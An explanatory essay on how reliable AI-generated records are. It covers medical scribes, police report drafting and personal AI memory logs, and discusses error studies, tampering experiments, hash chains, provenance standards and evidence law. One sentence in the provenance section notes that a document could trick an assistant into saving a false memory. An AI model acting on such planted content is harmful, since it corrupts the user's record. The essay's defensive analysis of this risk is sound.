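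Error rates also vary between products and between methods of counting. Fox and colleagues found errors in 21% of notes from one scribe and about 40% of notes from the other two, though the products had received the consultations in different ways. The share of notes with at least one error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on what they counted as an error. A doctor's success with one scribe therefore doesn't reliably predict her success with another.

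Human notes also contain mistakes, but many studies don't count them. The emergency department audit found six omissions in its AI drafts, but 58% of the notes that physicians had written by hand for the same cases lacked the same item. Fox and colleagues also describe a company's evaluation of its own scribe, in which raters flagged invented content in 31% of the AI's notes and 20% of physicians' notes.

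Two direct comparisons of AI and human notes had different results. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 AI notes with clinicians' usual notes of the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5, against 3.94) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). In a larger test at the US Veterans Health Administration, 18 human note takers scored higher than 11 AI scribes across five standard cases (HealthDay, 2026). But the human note takers worked from audio recordings, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The test therefore compared how well people and software write up a recording, and depended little on memory.

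Ana can't replay her conversation with the contractor. Without the assistant, she would have only what she remembered weeks later, and she would probably have forgotten far more than a clinician who writes a note the same day. The AI's record is almost certainly more reliable than her memory for details such as the brand of tiles or the day he could start. It is less clear which is more reliable on whether she agreed to pay, because that is the part she is most likely to remember and scribes have made this kind of mistake.

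People who start from an AI's draft may also let through errors that they wouldn't have made themselves. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, junior doctors edited summaries of hospital stays, some written by an AI and some by physicians. Senior doctors then rated the edited versions. They rated the two kinds equal in overall quality and the AI-drafted ones more complete, but about one point worse on a ten-point scale for invented content. Most of the inventions were minor. This study comes closer than the other workplace studies to testing whether reliance does harm. However, it compares summaries by who wrote the first draft, so it can't show whether months of using a scribe make doctors worse at checking.

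The order of work may affect whether people catch errors. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, 47 first-year medical students wrote their own notes of a practice consultation before they saw the AI's version, then revised theirs with its help. The quality of their notes generally didn't decline. Writing first let them compare the AI's note with an account it hadn't influenced.

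## Do warnings and checking habits help?

People catch more false entries after learning that someone has just tampered with their record, though many people still miss them. Pereira and colleagues showed this in two experiments with saved word lists.

In Experiment 1, 32 students saved five lists of words. After each list they took the same kind of test as in Risko and colleagues' third experiment, rating each word with their file available. The researchers secretly added a word to the fourth list. After that test, they told each student which word they had added and asked whether the student had noticed it. Then they added another word to the fifth list. Of the students, 94% accepted the first added word and 72% accepted the second, a difference of only seven people. Every student got the warning, so practice or tiredness could have contributed to the drop.

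Experiment 2 had 160 online participants, and only half learned about the first added word. With their saved list on the screen, they typed the words they thought they had originally seen.

| | List 4 | List 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Warned after list 4: reported the added word | 78% | 41% |
| Warned after list 4: reported the real word before it | 93% | 90% |
| Not warned: reported the added word | 65% | 58% |
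| Not warned: reported the real word before it | 94% | 88% |

The researchers treated both groups the same until after list 4, so the gap between 78% and 65% is probably due to chance. The warning reduced acceptance by 17 percentage points if we compare only the results for list 5, or by 30 points if we compare how far acceptance fell in each group. The true effect probably lies between the two.

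The warned participants seem to have become better at telling the false word from the real one. Acceptance of the false word fell from 78% to 41%, while acceptance of the real word fell only from 93% to 90%. If the warning had only made people stricter about accepting any word, acceptance of the real word would have fallen to about 68%, by the signal detection formula.

Perhaps they compared the file with their memory more carefully. But the warning also came before they studied the fifth list, so they may have tried harder to memorise it, as people seem to do when they don't expect to have their file. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the difference matters to Ana because a warning that appears when she opens her log comes too late to improve her memory of 3 March.

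### Why a general disclaimer does less

Pereira's participants learned that a particular word in their own file was false, minutes after most of them had accepted it. AI products usually warn only that their output may contain mistakes. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested such a disclaimer in research with 1,223 people who read a misleading AI-written article. According to Scimex's *How do we reduce the influence of AI misinformation?*, the disclaimer had no impact, and the article influenced people whether or not they knew an AI had written it. The researchers measured how people reasoned about a topic, not how they remembered an event, so the result applies to Ana only indirectly.

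Such disclaimers might fail because they appear beside true and false entries alike, so they give Ana no reason to doubt one entry more than another. A warning that appeared mainly on doubtful entries would be more useful. The software might, for example, flag an entry because the recording was noisy or two people spoke at once. To use invented figures, if one entry in 20 were false and the software flagged 60% of the false entries and 5% of the true ones, a flagged entry would have about a 39% chance of being false. However, a flag based on sound quality would miss an entry that an intruder had typed in.

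### Looking for errors

People also do better when they set out to find mistakes. In *Reducing the Impact of AI-Generated Misinformation on Memory and Perception*, 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report of it, which was either accurate or contained false information. They then took memory tests and rated their impressions. The false information impaired participants' memory and changed their impressions, especially among those who identified strongly with the police.

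The researchers tested two safeguards, actively looking for errors in the report and watching body-camera footage, and both reduced the effects on people's memory and impressions. They call the safeguards "largely effective" in the paper's abstract, but describe only "partial protection" in a conference poster, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026). It seems safer to go by the more modest wording.

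Ana can look for errors without any special equipment. But the participants searched a single report, while her log may hold thousands of entries, nearly all correct. People who rarely find an error become more likely to miss one.

Footage is harder to get because many devices don't keep their recordings, and it doesn't rule out bias. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) studied what people remember from an officer's report and his body-camera footage. People who identified more with the police recalled more information that agreed with the report.

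### Remembering first and keeping a note

Ana could try to recall the conversation before she asks the assistant about it. In *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2024) similarly recommends that police officers give a statement before they see any video, because later information can change what a person remembers. An officer's memory and the video are separate pieces of evidence, but a report that an AI drafts from the video only repeats the video. For similar reasons, Upturn's *The Illusion of Accuracy* proposes limiting officers' review of footage through a two-step process called "clean reporting."

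The case is stronger for Ana than for the police, because an officer who watches genuine footage first will take in a mostly accurate record, while Ana would take in the false entry.

Some officers prefer to watch the footage before writing their report because they fear that inconsistencies between the two will damage their credibility (Anderson et al., 2025). Ana won't be cross-examined, but a note that contradicted her log could be awkward in a dispute with the contractor.

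Recalling a conversation before reading the assistant's answer gives people limited protection. They may remember little after several weeks, and the answer can still alter their memory. A written note doesn't change, but the study of medical students who wrote their own notes first didn't measure how many of the AI's errors they caught.

Some police software starts from the officer's own account. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes products in which officers type the relevant facts or answer spoken questions. Stanley suggests that officers record a spoken account, which software could transcribe and tidy up, and that the department keep the audio.

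Keeping a person's original words makes it possible to check the AI's version against them. In Draft One, officers can dictate or type details before the software writes the report. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the software works these details into the draft and does not store the officer's own words, so nobody can compare the two afterward. Ana could lose the same check if she dictated her note to the assistant, which might merge it with its own summary.

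She should therefore keep the note somewhere else. Writing it herself isn't enough, since the participants in the word-list experiments typed their files themselves and the researchers still altered them. It would be better still to send the contractor a message that evening, thanking him for coming and saying that she will think about the price. The message would be dated, and he would have a copy and could object if he remembered the conversation differently.

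### Checking on the same day

Checking entries on the day they are made should help, because people miss more changes after a delay, as they did with altered answers about their own misdeeds. This is indirect evidence for a daily habit. A direct test would ask some owners to review their records every evening and others to wait, then compare how many false entries each group caught.

A short delay does not guarantee that people will notice a false entry, either. Pereira's participants got their lists back after a 30-second task, and 41% of those who had just learned about the tampering still reported the next false word.

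A careless review might even do harm, because a false entry that Ana skims that evening may feel familiar weeks later. Checking that evening has more certain practical benefits. The contractor will still remember what he said, and if the product deletes transcripts after a time, it is less likely to have deleted this one.

### Planting errors to keep people alert

Most airports use software that projects images of banned items onto X-ray pictures of real luggage and tells screeners whether they caught or missed each one. This method, called threat image projection, helps screeners by making targets more common and by giving them feedback they would otherwise seldom get, because real threats are rare. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar operators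 and industrial inspectors.

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of test items that are representative of the banned ones to measure each screener's performance.

Draft One can plant errors too, if a police department turns the setting on. The examples in Axon's guide include a spy network of highly trained squirrels and a criminal sentenced to walk the plank in a community pool. Officers can't submit the report until they remove the planted sentences.

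Catching errors like these can show that an officer has read the draft, but not that he has compared it with what happened. In Heber City, a draft said an officer had turned into a frog, a real error that could easily pass for one Axon had planted. Officers would therefore be practising on the kind of mistake they were likely to catch anyway. Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol* reports that prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse AI-written narratives, partly because of less obvious errors, some of which "are so small that they will be missed in review".

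Another setting in Draft One requires officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can meet the requirement without checking any facts. Officers also have to change drafts that are already accurate.

Many police departments do not use the planted-error setting. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive: "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". In Colorado, Westword found that the Frederick and Wheat Ridge departments used the setting, while Arvada and Westminster had disabled it. Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025) describes a Mother Jones investigation of the same problem.

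It is hard to find out whether either setting helps officers catch real errors. In 2025 EFF, a digital civil liberties group, criticised Draft One for leaving no record of which parts of a report the AI had written. Without that record, nobody can tell how often officers correct the AI's mistakes. Axon's guide now describes an option to keep the AI's original draft, but it is off by default.

The word lists are better evidence that planted errors could help with personal records, because Pereira's warning was in effect a planted error followed by feedback. The added word was as ordinary as the real ones, and people who learned about it did better on the next list. The experiment ended after that list, so it can't show how long the improvement would last. Of the people who got the warning, 40% said they had noticed the first added word, but only 22% had left it out, so a test should record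 what people do and not just ask them.

If an assistant planted errors in Ana's log, she might close the app before it corrected her. Even a prompt correction may not remove every trace of an error from her memory, as Clark and colleagues found with doctored video. It would be safer to put the errors in a short quiz about the previous day, reveal them immediately and never write them to the log.

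### What checking costs

Checking uses time that the AI was supposed to save. Stanley describes a randomised trial in which officers with AI drafting software finished their reports no faster than other officers. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for 90 days and gave it up because it didn't save them significant time. But a spokesman for the Arvada police told Westword that it had made report writing 50 to 60% more efficient. None of these results shows how much time officers spent checking. Still, a department that bought the software to save time has a reason to turn off anything that slows its officers down.

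Warnings may also become less effective over time. Even the useful flag in the invented example would be wrong about six times out of ten, so Ana might learn to ignore it.

People can also be too suspicious of a record. In the first three rounds of Pereira's Experiment 2, before anyone had tampered with the lists, the people who would later leave out the first added word reported 80% of the real words, compared with 93% for everyone else. Acceptance of real words fell no further among people who received the warning than among those who didn't, so a specific warning about one false entry may be less damaging than a general habit of doubting the record. If Ana stopped believing her log altogether, she would also lose the correct dosing intervals and appointments.

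### What Ana could do

Ana can't check everything, so she should focus on entries about money, health and promises. After a conversation about any of these, she could spend a minute writing down what the two of them had settled and left open. Two notes a week would take less than two hours a year. On 3 March the note might have read, "Bathroom about 4,000. Told him I'd think about it."

If she didn't keep a note, she can still write down what she remembers before asking the assistant. Then she should read its answer as though it contained a mistake, checking separately who said each thing, whether it was a decision or a suggestion, and whether the amount and date are right. Looking for errors has better experimental support than keeping a note, but a note gives her evidence that doesn't depend on her memory.

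If the answer and her note disagree, asking the assistant again won't help, because it will probably find the same entry. She needs to check the contractor's written quote or a message from around that date. If the entry turns out to be false, that is the kind of specific warning that worked in Pereira's experiments, and she should recheck whatever else the log says about the contractor.

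## Can provenance tools detect what people miss?

All 72 students in Risko and colleagues' first experiment copied out a word that a researcher had secretly typed into their file. A simple program could have caught that change every time without understanding the text. Provenance is a checkable account of where a record came from and what people or software have done to it. Provenance tools can expose tampering that looks plausible to a human reader, but they do little about a mistake the AI made before it saved the entry.

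### Hashes, chains and signatures

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, which serves as the text's fingerprint. The same text always gives the same number, and a changed text should give a different one. In a tamper-evident log, the software hashes each new entry together with the previous hash:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n)

H is the hash function and h(n) is the hash after entry n. Each hash depends on all the entries up to that point.

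A toy version of H, simple enough to work by hand, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of words in the new entry and keeps the last two digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash. In this example, Ana's device saved four entries on 3 March and someone later rewrote the second.

| Entry | Original text | Hash | Text after tampering | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The contractor arrived. | 03 | The contractor arrived. | 03 |
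| 2 | Ana will think about the price. | 27 | Ana agreed to pay the contractor 4,000 euros. | 29 |
| 3 | The contractor can start in April. | 95 | The contractor can start in April. | 09 |
| 4 | The contractor left. | 68 | The contractor left. | 66 |

The original second entry has six words, so its hash is 7 × 3 + 6 = 27. The false one has eight, so its hash is 29. The hashes of entries 3 and 4 also change, even though nobody edited those entries, because each hash is calculated from the previous one.

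An intruder who changed only the text would leave the old hashes behind, and a program that recalculated them would find the mismatch. A more careful intruder would also replace the hashes, making the log consistent again. The chain therefore protects Ana only if someone else holds a copy of the last hash. If her device had sent "68" to her brother that evening, he could detect the change by comparing that number with the 66 in the altered log, without seeing any of the entries. But they couldn't tell from the 68 alone which entry had changed or what it used to say, so Ana would also need a backup.

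With the toy function, a false entry can easily have the same hash as the original. "Ana agreed to pay 4,000 euros" has six words, like the original, and also gives 27. Cryptographers design real hash functions, such as SHA-256, so that nobody can find a second text with the same hash. In 1995 the company Surety began printing a hash of its customers' records in the *New York Times* every week. To change an old record unnoticed, someone would have had to alter every copy of the newspaper.

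A digital signature adds evidence of who produced a hash. Ana's device would hold a secret key and publish a matching public one. It would use the secret key to sign the number 68, and her brother could use the public key to confirm that the signature came from that device and matched that number. Forging a signature without the secret key should be infeasible. Signing methods become less secure over time, so someone keeping a record for decades may have to sign it again with a newer method.

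These checks work equally well on changes that people find very hard to notice. Deleting a sentence changes the hash just as adding one does, although Maki's students could barely detect missing details after a week. Moving an event to another day also changes the hash, and Storms would seldom have noticed such a change in his own diary.

### What gets past them

Hashing and signing don't help if the entry was false when the device saved it. Suppose the summariser records "let me think" as an agreement. The device hashes and signs the false sentence like any other, and the hash chain preserves it. The same would happen if a document tricked the assistant into saving a false memory. Signing could even make matters worse if the user took a valid signature as a sign that the entry was true.

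A device can also accurately record a staged event. Someone could play a synthetic copy of Ana's voice agreeing to the price near her pendant, and the recording would pass every later check.

A thief with the secret key could sign invented entries but couldn't rewrite anything covered by a hash Ana's brother already held. Ana's partner wouldn't need to steal the key, because the app would sign any edit he made on her unlocked phone as hers. The log could preserve the earlier version, but Ana would have to look at it and realise she hadn't made the change.

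Correct hashes don't show whether the device failed to record a conversation. If it recorded only four of five conversations, the four entries would still look like a complete record. The software could add an entry every hour even when nothing had happened, so that a period with the device switched off would leave a visible gap. Jawaid and colleagues take a related precaution in REMORA, their memory assistant, which shows the user when it has failed to process a recording. They think the worst failure the system could produce is a user falsely believing that it captured a conversation.

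### A summary is a new text

Suppose Ana's device did keep and sign the audio of 3 March. The signature covers only that file. The transcript, which software made from the audio, and the summary are separate files. The company could sign all three, which would show that its software had produced them but not that the summary matched the conversation. To check that, Ana needs a link from each sentence in the summary to the passage behind it. A link from "Ana agreed to pay the contractor 4,000 euros" would take her to her own words, "sounds good, let me think".

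In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a standard for describing such links. It covers entities, such as a recording or a sentence; activities, such as transcribing; and agents, the people or software responsible. A PROV record could show that the sentence about the 4,000 euros derives from lines 40 to 44 of the transcript and that a particular version of a language model wrote it. If Ana corrected line 42, the software could find every summary, budget item and draft email that derived from it. But PROV only provides the vocabulary, so a record can be well formed even if the software has attached the wrong lines to a sentence.

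C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a newer standard for photographs, video, audio and documents. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded the coalition in 2021. A camera or editing program attaches a signed manifest to a file, with a hash of the content and a list of what the program did to it. If the file was made from an earlier one, the manifest can list the earlier file as an "ingredient". If the woman who added sunshine to her holiday photo had used a tool with C2PA, she could have seen the edit in the manifest years later.

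However, the manifest is easy to lose. Many websites strip it from uploaded files, and screenshots don't include it. C2PA also works better for photographs than for the log's short statements. A manifest for a summary could list the audio as its ingredient without showing which ten seconds support which sentence.

### REMORA as an example

REMORA, from November 2026, comes close to what Ana needs. For each item, it stores the time, the speaker, a summary, the exact transcript passage and the passage's place in the conversation. When the user asks a question, a language model may answer only from the records the search finds, and it is supposed to say that the memory isn't available if none supports an answer. The source appears alongside the answer because Jawaid and colleagues think people won't use evidence that takes several taps to reach.

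This design makes it harder for the model to fabricate something while answering, but it protects less against earlier mistakes. A reply that repeats a false agreement from the stored summary still counts as "grounded" because a stored record supports it. Jawaid and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that the record matches what people said. They also describe relying on the model to assess whether the records are sufficient as weaker than applying a fixed cut-off to the search results.

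They argue that the stored passage is the only available defence against transcription errors. It is a good defence against a bad summary, since Ana could read "let me think" for herself, but a poor one against a bad transcript, because the passage comes from the transcript. If the software transcribed "fourteen hundred" as "four thousand", the passage would contain the same wrong figure as the summary. Only the audio, a written quote or someone's memory could reveal the mistake.

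In Jawaid and colleagues' tests, transcription software got 5.7% of the words wrong on clear recordings of people reading aloud, 10.0% with a mild room echo and 10.6% with loud background noise. It left out at most 0.4% of the words in each of these conditions and in a set with speakers who were harder to transcribe. The software mostly wrote a different word instead, so the transcript stayed fluent and gave a reader little reason for suspicion. These figures come from fewer than half of the planned recordings, and two people talking in Ana's flat would probably be harder to transcribe than someone reading aloud.

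Ten people who reported memory difficulties also tried REMORA in short, scripted situations. Direct questions usually brought up the right memory, which is encouraging, but the researchers were in the room and the delays were short. For a stricter test, the researchers wrote 250 questions about 25 conversations, including 70 about things nobody had mentioned, to see whether the system would decline to answer. They have not yet reported how well it finds the right record, stays faithful to it or declines. REMORA's design is well reasoned, but there is no evidence so far that its answers are more reliable than anyone else's.

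Links from claims to sources also can't show what a summary left out, because they start from what it includes. *Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something* (Saunders, 2026) describes a study of 35 meetings in which 97% of the summaries by one older model lacked some information. Newer models do better. Saunders suggests opening the transcript after a meeting and searching for a decision that ought to be in the summary, which takes about four minutes. Software could make this easier by highlighting every passage the summary used. Ana could then skim the rest, where her doubts about the price might be.

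### Who keeps the log, and who can delete from it?

Even with a chain of hashes, the assistant's operator usually stores the log. With Solid, a project started by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, each person instead keeps their data in a "pod" with a host they choose, and apps need permission to read it or write to it. If Ana's log were in a pod, she could change assistants without losing it, and she could let an app read old entries without letting it rewrite them. But an assistant needs write access to keep a log, and Solid doesn't check whether the entries are true.

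Researchers were worried about tampering with personal records before today's AI assistants existed. Agon Bexheti, who worked with Marc Langheinrich and colleagues in Lugano, Switzerland, studied systems that capture photographs and other cues to help people remember their lives. In his 2019 doctoral thesis, he warned that an attacker who added, removed or changed this material might make people remember events that never happened, or forget real ones sooner. The defenses he proposed included trusted sensors and secure protocols for capturing and storing the material. These protect a photograph well, but an AI summary needs further protection because it is written after the capture.

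Permanent logs also conflict with people's wish to delete things. Of the 50 people Jawaid and colleagues surveyed, 92% were at least slightly concerned about privacy. European law lets people require companies to erase personal data in many circumstances, and Ana's log contains the contractor's words as well as her own. Yet if she simply removed entry 2 from the four-entry log, every later hash check would fail.

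There is a way round this. The software can combine each entry with a long random number r(n), hash the two together, and put only the result into the chain:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), H(entry n, r(n)))

To delete an entry, the system erases the text and the random number but keeps the inner hash, so the chain can still be verified. Nobody can confirm a guess, such as "Ana agreed to pay 4,000 euros", by hashing it, because they would also need the random number. Any backup copies of the text would have to be deleted too. The remaining hash shows that an entry once existed, and whether it still counts as personal data is a legal question.

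REMORA's designers put more weight on complete deletion. An early version used three separate databases, and if a deletion failed in one of them, the system could still retrieve the "deleted" memory. They moved everything into one database so that the record, its embedding, its tags and any citations of it disappear together. After a correction, however, the system keeps the earlier version.

Complete deletion protects an owner's privacy, but it also lets an intruder remove Ana's refusal without leaving any record. A permanent mark would reveal the intruder's deletion, and could also show a controlling partner that Ana had deleted something. No single setting is right for both situations, so a product should probably let the owner choose when she sets up the log.

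### Do people use the evidence?

A program can compare hashes on its own, but a person still has to read a source passage and decide what a provenance label means, and people sometimes draw the wrong conclusion. In 2023 Kevin Feng and colleagues compared how 595 people in the United States and Britain judged social media posts with and without provenance information. The information often made people more doubtful of deceptive posts, especially when it showed that someone had combined several images. But when the provenance was incomplete or invalid, some people also disbelieved honest posts. Ana might distrust an old but genuine photo in her archive for the same reason.

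A missing label can also make people too trusting. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false news headlines and found that people then rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. People seem to have assumed that someone had checked the unmarked headlines and found nothing wrong. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, which made it clear that an unmarked headline might be unchecked. An assistant could apply this by marking every entry as "matches the recording", "doesn't match" or "not checked". News headlines differ from entries in a personal log, so this would need its own test.

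People rarely open sources, at least in everyday computer use. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a page of Google results included an AI summary, they clicked on one of the summary's links in about 1% of visits. Saunders describes a survey by Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon in which 23 of 319 office workers reported checking a source that an AI tool had cited. Workers who had more confidence in the tool said they thought less critically about its output. A common reason for not checking was that the task, such as summarizing meeting minutes, seemed too trivial.

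Ana might still check the source of a 4,000-euro claim despite these numbers, since most searches matter far less. Some readers can check a summary only against its source, because they weren't there to hear what was said. Saunders also describes a Microsoft trial with 7,137 workers, in which those who had the company's AI tool were more likely to arrive over five minutes late for meetings and leave more than ten minutes early.

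Since so few people click, it makes sense for the software to check first. It could compare each claim about money or a promise with its source passage and show Ana the passage without being asked. REMORA's pilot could have tested whether people read a source already on the screen, but the published observations don't cover that.

### When a court receives the record

Courts can require evidence that private owners seldom ask for. In April 2026 a federal court in California had to decide how to treat an AI transcript in *Camarillo Hospitality v. G6 Hospitality*, a dispute between a hotel franchisee and its franchisor. The judge had ordered the two sides to meet and narrow their disagreements, and the transcription service Otter.ai automatically transcribed their Microsoft Teams meeting. Camarillo submitted the transcript as proof that G6 had admitted breaking an earlier order. G6's lawyer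 objected that someone had recorded him without his consent.

According to Lathrop GPM's *California Federal Court Orders Hospitality Franchisor to Show Cause Regarding Civil Contempt*, the court concluded that both sides generally did not know how the service worked or whether its record was accurate. Saunders quotes the judge's reason for not considering the transcript: "no party has made any effort to demonstrate its accuracy or trustworthiness." The court did not find the transcript wrong or make a general rule against AI transcripts. It ruled for Camarillo on the main point without the transcript, and told G6 to hand over $406,958 or explain why the court should not hold it in contempt.

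A hash could have shown that nobody had edited the transcript since Otter.ai made it, but the judge wanted to know whether Otter.ai had transcribed the words correctly. The original audio, or a participant who had compared the transcript with it, would have been more useful.

How much proof a court will want is still uncertain. In August, a plaintiff in Nevada asked to use an AI voice recorder as a second record of witness interviews. The court found no procedural problem with the request and left the other questions open. In *Use of an A.I. Recorder in Depositions*, Berman asks who will have to show that such a tool is reliable and whether it has a known error rate.

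Some U.S. federal evidence rules already apply. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a machine's output by describing the process and showing that it gives accurate results. Since 2017, Rule 902(14) has let a qualified person certify that a copy of electronic data matches the original, usually by comparing hashes. Lawyers can confuse these two kinds of proof. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses an official memo on the complaint that Rule 901(b)(9) conflates authenticity with reliability. The memo cautioned that abolishing the rule could cause trouble for simpler machine evidence.

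The law is less clear when an ordinary witness repeats an AI's conclusion. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who points out that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin looks to hearsay law for a solution, but the federal committee responsible for the evidence rules thinks hearsay law probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI.

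The committee instead drafted a new Rule 707. The latest version, in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), would require someone who offers AI output without an expert to show that it rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Ordinarily that would mean bringing in an expert to explain the system. The other side would also have to receive notice. But the draft covers only evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Anyone who was in Ana's flat could testify about what she said to the contractor without being an expert, so a summary of their conversation might fall outside the rule.

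Rule 707 may never take effect. In May the committee decided not to recommend it for now, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date it could take effect more than three years away. Critics had argued that the rule was too broad, or that there was no problem to solve yet. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

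The committee has treated deliberate fakes as a separate problem. Baker Botts, a law firm, describes a draft rule under which a person who challenged a recording would first have to present some evidence of AI fabrication. The other side would then have to prove that the recording was more likely genuine than not, a higher standard than today's. The committee hasn't adopted this draft either, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) notes that courts have reported few such cases so far. The present system leaves the decision to judges and juries. The article featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) argues that this system assumes people can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work.

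People can also use doubt about AI to deny a true record. In *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026), the Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee explains new guidance that warns judges about both fabricated evidence and false claims that genuine evidence is fake. In a recent Ontario case, the court accepted that deepfakes exist but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police footage. If Ana's log correctly recorded the contractor's promise to start in April, he could still blame the AI for the entry. A hash that her brother had held since 3 March would rule out editing after that date, but not a transcription error.

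Proving that the AI was reliable could also cost more than the dispute is worth. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports fears that Rule 707 would favour parties who could afford technical experts.
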